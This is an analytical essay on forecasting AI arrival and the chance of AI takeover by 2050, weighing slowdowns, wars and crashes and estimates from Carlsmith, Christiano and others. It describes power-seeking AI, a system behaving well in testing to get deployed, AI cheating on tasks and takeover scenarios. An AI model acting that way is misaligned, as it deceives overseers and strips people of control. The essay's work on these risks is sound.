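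Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027, with auditors checking the company's records, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a longer slowdown. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a waiting period before deployment if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period works better over the long run.

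The US could start a slowdown without China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which train their models on the output of American ones and could steal American methods. This makes a slowdown of about a year more likely, since it needs no treaty. But if China kept going, a long American slowdown would eventually let Chinese companies take the lead. Lifland thinks the current American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he wants.

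The politics of 2026 give little reason to expect a long slowdown soon. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the *tools* for pacing AI. Doing everything in their letter would not delay AI, though it would make a later slowdown easier to enforce. Vague guardrails agreed between the US and China would not delay AI either. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

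Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). Earlier that month, he had told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, so a modest waiting period is possible. But a binding slowdown of several years looks unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right that a SAR will arrive in 2027, a slowdown under the next president would come too late to delay it, though it might still delay superintelligence or AI control.

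### Wars, pandemics and crashes

The US officials in The Straits Times' report consider an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely, partly because anti-corruption campaigns have disrupted China's military. China may also be hoping that the 2028 election brings a friendlier Taiwanese government, so the risk may rise if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again. A simulation should therefore put most of the risk after 2028. The amount of risk is harder to estimate, because "unlikely" officially means 20–45% in US intelligence assessments, but an official talking to a journalist might mean 5%.

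A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, but existing data centres elsewhere would keep running. Suppose the world's computing power stopped growing for five years while companies built factories in other countries. If half of AI progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, and the methods kept improving at the same rate, AI able to displace humans would arrive about two and a half years late. If better methods also depended on growing computing power, the delay would be the full five years. A war might also lead governments to spend far more on AI, which would shorten the delay.

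How long a nuclear war would delay AI depends on who fights it. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than ten million people but leave nearly all the world's chip factories and large data centres intact. A war between the US and China or Russia could end AI development for decades. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 8%. If the risk is the same every year, these forecasts imply a chance of roughly 1% to 3% by 2050.

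As with AGI, the superforecasters' numbers aren't very consistent. In the 2024 study, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that a war would kill ten million people by 2045, a much smaller disaster. The two groups may have had different members, but the difference between 1% and 3% probably means little.

Pandemics show why likelihood and delay need separate estimates. Another pandemic as deadly as Covid is about as likely as not within 25 years, but Covid barely slowed AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessor, during the first wave in 2020. Most AI research is done on computers that people can operate from home, so a pandemic would have to be far deadlier to stop it for years. The tournament's figures for all catastrophes, including nuclear war and AI itself, put an upper limit on that risk. They imply a 3–7% chance that a catastrophe kills more than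 a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming a constant yearly rate.

A financial crash is more likely than any of these catastrophes and would probably delay AI by a year or two. If investors lost confidence and computing power grew half as fast for three years, AI would arrive a year and a half late, assuming, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that progress slows in proportion. A crash need not stop a technology from spreading. During the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the number of people using the internet kept growing.

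The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was much milder. The Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026), and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. In October, traders had given only a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that the odds of the S&P 500 share index passing 8,000 in 2026 dropped from 72% to 6% in just over five weeks, so a market price can quickly become useless as an input to a forecast. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for data centres, but a fall of this size wouldn't by itself stop companies from building them.

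Local opposition could also slow construction. Political Wire (November 2026) reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Developers can move to towns that will accept them, but moving takes time, and they may run out of places with enough electricity. If such votes made computing power grow 10% more slowly for five years, AI would arrive about six months later under the same assumption.

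### Which estimates matter most

A short formula gives the effect of each interruption. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that AI arrives by year *t* if nothing interrupts it. Suppose that if AI hasn't arrived by year *s*, there is a probability *p* that an interruption starts then and delays it by *D* years, with no catching up. The chance of arrival by year *t* falls by

$$p \times \left[F(t) - F(\max(s,\ t - D))\right]$$

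The bracketed term is the probability that AI would have arrived between the start of the interruption and the deadline, but the delay pushes its arrival past the deadline.

The table applies this to two forecasts for 2050 that assume no interruption. In the slow one, AI has a 4% yearly rate of arrival and a 62% chance of arriving by 2050. In the fast one, the rate is 15% and the chance is 97%. Every interruption starts in 2030, and the probabilities are illustrative.

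| Interruption | Chance | Delay | Points lost by 2050, slow forecast | Points lost by 2050, fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 80% | 3 months | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cap on computing for research | 20% | 1 year | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Financial crash | 30% | 2 years | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| War over Taiwan | 15% | 5 years | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Plan A | 12.5% | 10 years | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 30 years | 2.3 | 2.6 |
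| Long restriction, low estimate | 10% | 30 years | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Long restriction, high estimate | 50% | 30 years | 23 | 26 |

An 80% chance of a three-month delay hardly affects the forecast, while a 10% chance of a thirty-year delay lowers it by about five points. With the low estimate for a long restriction, the losses total about 12 points in the slow forecast, leaving roughly a 50% chance of arrival by 2050, and about 10 points in the fast one, leaving roughly 87%. Adding the losses together gives only an approximate total, because some interruptions would rule out others and some delays would extend others.

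The length of a restriction matters as much as its likelihood. Barnett's estimate covers any delay of more than ten years. Under the high estimate, a thirty-year delay would lower the fast forecast by 26 points, but a twelve-year delay would lower it by only 7. People who expect AI soon can therefore believe that a decade-long pause is quite likely and still be nearly certain that AI will arrive by 2050.

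Short delays matter much more for an earlier deadline. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the 13 months from the start of December 2026. A four-month delay would lower that to about 35%. The waiting period, which made almost no difference to the 2050 forecast, would affect this one more than any war or pandemic that might happen in 2027.

A short delay can also make a long one more likely, which is why Larsen and Dean want a one-year delay. In the slow forecast, a one-year delay that is certain to happen and starts now directly takes 1.6 percentage points off the chance of arrival by 2050. But suppose that each year until AI arrives, governments have a 5% chance of agreeing on a thirty-year halt. The extra year gives them another 5% chance in nearly all the scenarios where AI would have arrived by 2050, which lowers the forecast by about three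 more points.

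## What alignment changes, and how likely AI control is by 2050

Wars, bans and crashes change when powerful AI arrives, while success at alignment mostly changes what happens afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to displace humans has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, that developers have a 70% chance of aligning it, and that unaligned AI always takes control. The chance that such AI arrives and people stay in charge is then 56%, and the chance of AI control is 24%. Raising the chance of alignment to 90% cuts the chance of AI control to 8% but leaves the chance of arrival at 80%.

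A forecaster should therefore subtract the chance of successful alignment when estimating a date for AI control, but not for economic displacement. Aligned AI can do people's jobs just as well, as it does in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### When alignment does affect the date

AI that ignores instructions or cheats on its tasks isn't very useful. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that even reckless developers won't knowingly deploy a system that obviously fails to do what they want. Fixing visible misalignment therefore makes AI's effects arrive sooner. For example, alignment research by Paul Christiano and others produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method helped companies turn language models into products that people wanted to use.

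Serious failures could also lead to a pause. Carlsmith expects them to trigger product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans on some systems, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the US. Developers might also stop voluntarily. Lifland quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

But these delays would have little effect on a forecast for 2050. If there is a 15% chance that alignment failures cause a ten-year delay starting in 2030, the chance of arrival by 2050 falls by one to three percentage points. The most dangerous systems might cause no delay, because a system that behaves well during testing in order to be deployed would reach the market on schedule.

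### Losing control to AI that obeys

People might also lose control to AI that does what its owners tell it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI provides the labour, the tax revenue and the armies, these institutions can ignore what most people want. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that waits for human managers to approve every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Eventually people may depend too heavily on AI's decisions to take back control.

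The main weakness of this argument is that aligned AI would also give people excellent advice. They could ask where things were heading, and voters could tax AI companies or require human approval for important decisions while they still had the power to. Competition would have to defeat such efforts almost everywhere. That could happen over many decades, but 2050 is early, because AI would have to take over most of the work of governing and people would then have to lose the ability to reverse this.

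Most estimates of losing control leave out the possibility that people freely and permanently hand power to AI, which would be AI control but not a takeover. Carlsmith, for example, counts only unintended disempowerment caused by AI that seeks power against people's wishes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith first published his report in April 2021. It concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, makes plans to achieve goals, and understands how power would help. He split the route from such AI to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the chance that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their answers.

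| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
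| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. A forecast of AI control should stop at the fifth premise, since AI would be in control whether or not the result was such a catastrophe.

Superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, against Carlsmith's 21%, but they thought people were much more likely to contain the failures. Including the fourth and fifth premises lowers Carlsmith's probability to about 5% and theirs to about 0.5%. When superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, they gave it 1%, five times what their separate answers imply.

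In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. His low and high estimates for every premise had given totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The main objection is that using six premises makes the total too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, used a shorter version with three premises. Carlsmith had given these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, for the same total of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple stage fallacy.

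The fallacy can't explain most of that gap, since both men used the same three premises. Soares thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design nanomachines that kill everyone at once, and could hire people over the internet to make the first parts. People might then get no warning from an earlier trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith replied that stories of a sudden takeover are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability. They disagree about how much an AI could do by thinking, so rearranging the premises won't settle the question.

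Philosophers have also criticised the argument for assuming too much danger. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to these theorems. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on a theorem, but anyone who gives his third premise a high probability needs evidence about how developers train AI systems.

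### Christiano's estimates in 2023

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI that humans build, and 7% to cases where that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that later does. Aligning one generation of AI may therefore not be enough to prevent a takeover. Christiano thought nearly all the takeover risk would come within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

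He gave a much higher chance, 46%, that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years, including through disasters in which AI never takes over. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die in that period, with 11 percentage points coming from AI takeover. His estimates imply that most people would survive in roughly half of AI takeovers. A forecaster who uses an estimate of extinction as an estimate of AI control will therefore underestimate the chance of AI control.

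The 22% doesn't come from a model, and Christiano said readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might say 33% one day and 66% another. A researcher with similar numbers suspected their agreement mostly showed how little information such estimates contain.

A more serious objection is that the 22% combines uncertainty about how hard alignment is with uncertainty about how hard people will try. Christiano thought that AI built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given realistic efforts. One critic put the risk above 95% unless society changed radically. Christiano answered that he had very little idea how real the problem was, and that someone confident it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his numbers. His estimate therefore reflects his uncertainty about the problem more than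 evidence that takeover is unlikely.

### Whether the average is misleading

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, argues that forecasters go wrong when they multiply single best guesses. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

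The author then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, the simulation randomly picked one respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds.

The results are so lopsided because a single low answer makes the whole product small. If five steps each have a 60% chance and the sixth has a 5% chance, the product is 0.4%. Raising one of the other five to 100% only brings it to 0.65%.

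But a forecaster who doesn't know which of several possible worlds is real needs the ordinary average across those worlds to get the chance of a catastrophe, and the headline figure isn't that average. Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasters' opinions, which is a different task. One commenter put the ordinary average of the essay's results at 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

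Picking each answer from a different person also removes the correlation between answers, which lowers the total just as averaging each step's probability across scenarios before multiplying does. People who think alignment is hard probably also think misaligned AI is hard to contain, so the simulation contains too many worlds in which one reassuring answer offsets five frightening ones.

The essay is more useful as a guide to what forecasters should investigate. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts differed greatly from the others on only one step, whether AI that has begun to cause damage would go on to disempower humanity. They gave this a 76% probability, while the average across all respondents was 57%. The essay also found that this step distinguished its safe worlds from its dangerous ones more than any other, leaving aside deliberate misuse. The superforecasters also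 disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether such AI would be contained.

People who know the subject are uncertain how large the risk is. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later paper whose model builds on Carlsmith's premises, fitted a distribution to his reviewers' answers. The median was about 9%, but about one in twenty experts would put the risk above 27%.

### When the risk depends on the arrival date

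If alignment takes time, AI is more dangerous the earlier it arrives. One forecast, posted online before 2025, gives a separate risk for each period in which AGI might arrive. Multiplying each risk by the chance that AGI arrives in that period gives the period's contribution to the total risk.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives then | Contribution, in percentage points |
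|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 |
| Total | 100% | | About 50 |

About 33 percentage points of the 50% risk come from AGI that arrives by 2060, and the other 17 or so from AGI that arrives later. If arrivals between 2040 and 2060 are spread evenly, about 27 points come from AGI that arrives by 2050. These dates are for the arrival of AGI, and the catastrophe might come years later.

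The forecaster gave alignment a 50% chance of success, divided among three scenarios. Alignment turns out to be fairly easy in 10% of all worlds, and hard technical work solves it without much help from governments in 20%. In the remaining 20%, solving it also requires governments or companies to slow AI down. Multiplying separate estimates for a slowdown and for alignment would therefore be a mistake, because in many worlds the slowdown is the reason alignment succeeds.

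Many people now expect AGI sooner than this forecast does. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, 25% in the 2030s, 15% between 2040 and 2060, and 10% later. If the risk for each period stays the same, with 60% for any arrival before 2030, the total risk rises only from 50% to 56%. But the part from AGI that arrives by 2050 nearly doubles, from 27% to about 48%.

### The case that AI control is near

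Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, warned in November of a severe risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week earlier he had called takeover a high risk within three years. Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

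His argument begins with AI companies automating their own research. That could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour, and produce AI much better than humans at almost everything. He thinks people would probably lose control of the systems they were building during this process. No current approach to alignment gives better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the plan is largely to hope that AI finds a solution along the way.

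Slowing down at that point might not help much. Christiano says very unsophisticated intruders recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company delayed a dangerous model, a rival could steal it, or the methods for building it, and continue. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months.

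People may also use systems they know are risky. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or help a country win a war, someone would put them to work, and anyone who refused would fall behind. The chimpanzees would gain influence by being useful, without having to break out.

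Other forecasters give similar warnings. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If they are right, there is little time left to solve alignment, and the dated forecast's 60% risk for early AGI is reasonable.

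The two numbers that Christiano gives for the next year allow a rough check. If takeover requires superintelligence, then

$$\frac{10\%}{33\%} \approx 30\%$$

is the chance that superintelligence would take over within that year, once it existed. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10% allows for one. Even so, 30% isn't much above his 22% from 2023, which would have implied a 7% risk for the coming year. Most of the new alarm comes from an earlier arrival date, not from a much gloomier view of alignment.

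The warning therefore depends heavily on whether automated AI research will produce superintelligence that quickly, which METR's evidence doesn't settle. Christiano's one in three already allows for considerable doubt about this. Someone who finds one in ten more realistic would, by the same reasoning, put the takeover risk for the year at about 3%.

### The case that people keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, each with its own delays. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. People are especially slow to let new technology make decisions where mistakes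 can kill, and regulators often require this caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI might be brilliant at planning, but it has power over a bank or an army only if people give it access. They expect much of human work to become directing and supervising AI. Organisations already use audits, limited permissions and separation of duties to control people who are cleverer than their managers, and they could use similar methods on AI. On this view, people have decades to notice and correct failures before AI could take control.

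AI's record at work gives this argument some support. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that AI models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities, although he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave many more years for alignment research. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) adds that physical experiments take time and that institutions, regulation and adoption could lag behind even superhuman AI.

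As one test of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By Alexander's account, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human limits in such fields come mostly from the world's unpredictability, though it doesn't show that AI can take over.

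Their argument about adoption is much stronger, but it may not apply to a takeover. A hospital can take twenty years to trust AI with diagnoses, which delays economic displacement. Christiano is worried about AI inside a company's data centre, where developers give it access because they want it to do research. He thinks an AI trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that humans couldn't compete with. If so, AI could take control before most businesses had adopted it. Slow adoption does protect people if taking control requires factories, robots and years of real-world practice.

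Carlsmith also doubts that power-seeking AI would necessarily succeed. He can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure and humans still containing and correcting them. After a frightening failure, governments might agree to restrictions that now seem impossible. This is the best reason to expect people to keep control even if alignment is difficult, but it depends on failures being slow and visible enough for people to respond.

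Superforecasters have given the lowest estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* implies that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and experts gave about 6%. AI was the largest single risk. Even if only half of AI takeovers ended in extinction, the superforecasters' 1% would imply at most about a 2% chance of takeover by 2100.

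The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and people worried about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and discussion, in which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%.

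These low numbers deserve some weight, because the sceptics have forecast well on other questions and at least some of them worked hard on this one. But superforecasters in the tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and nobody can yet score their forecasts of takeover. One participant also said that people hardly argued in his part of the tournament. The estimates are stronger evidence against extreme confidence in disaster than for a risk below 1%.

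### Low, middle and high estimates for 2050

A rough forecast of AI control by 2050 combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then with the chance that people lose control if it does. No source gives both for exactly this question, so each row pairs estimates from people with broadly similar views.

| Estimate | Arrival by 2050 | Loss of control, if it arrives | AI control by 2050 |
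|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40%, from LEAP's experts (spring 2026) | 6%, from Good Judgment's superforecasters (2023) | 2% |
| Middle | 60%, from Ord's distribution (2026) | 22%, from Christiano (2023) | 13% |
| High | 90%, from Jurkovic (November 2026), allowing for slowdowns | 50%, from Christiano's view of going at full speed (November 2026) | 45% |

The superforecasters' 6% is the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Since they gave only a 40% chance that losing power to AI would be such a catastrophe, the chance they would give to humans losing power might be as high as 15%. That would raise the low estimate from 2% to 6%.

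Ord didn't publish a figure for 2050, so the 60% is interpolated between his 50% chance by 2038 and his 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. His definition suits this calculation well because it requires AI that could take over the world if misaligned. As a check, Alexander's forecasts imply about a 47% chance of passing the point of no return by 2050 if there is no pause, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will then want to eliminate humanity. Multiplying these gives about 9%, a little below the middle estimate.

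The high estimate of 45% multiplies a 90% chance of such AI by 2050 by a 50% chance that it ends in disaster. A median of early 2028 would put almost all of the probability before 2050, and using 90% allows for long restrictions and catastrophes. The 50% is the chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, as paraphrased in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. It also matches the total in the dated forecast. Soares's figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe once such AI is possible, which would raise the estimate from 45% to 81%.

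The table treats loss of control as if it followed soon after arrival, which makes all three results slightly too high. It also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which makes them too low. Suppose that AI arrives by 2050 and doesn't take over, but that there is a 10% chance that people have irreversibly let it run things by then anyway. This would add about five percentage points to the middle estimate:

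$$60\% \times 78\% \times 10\% \approx 5\%$$

Most of the spread in the results comes from the chance of losing control. From the low row to the high one, the chance of arrival roughly doubles, while the chance of losing control becomes about eight times as large. If the chance of arrival stays at 60%, raising the chance of losing control from 6% to 50% raises the result from about 4% to 30%. If the chance of losing control stays at 22%, raising the chance of arrival from 40% to 90% raises the result only from about 9% to 20%.

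Two people who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can therefore still disagree widely about how likely it is that AI will be in control by 2050. They would learn more from arguing about whether people could contain an AI that had started to seek power than from comparing dates. The arrival date matters much more for forecasts of the next few years, because superintelligence that arrives in either 2027 or 2040 could take over by 2050, but only one that arrives in 2027 could take over that year.
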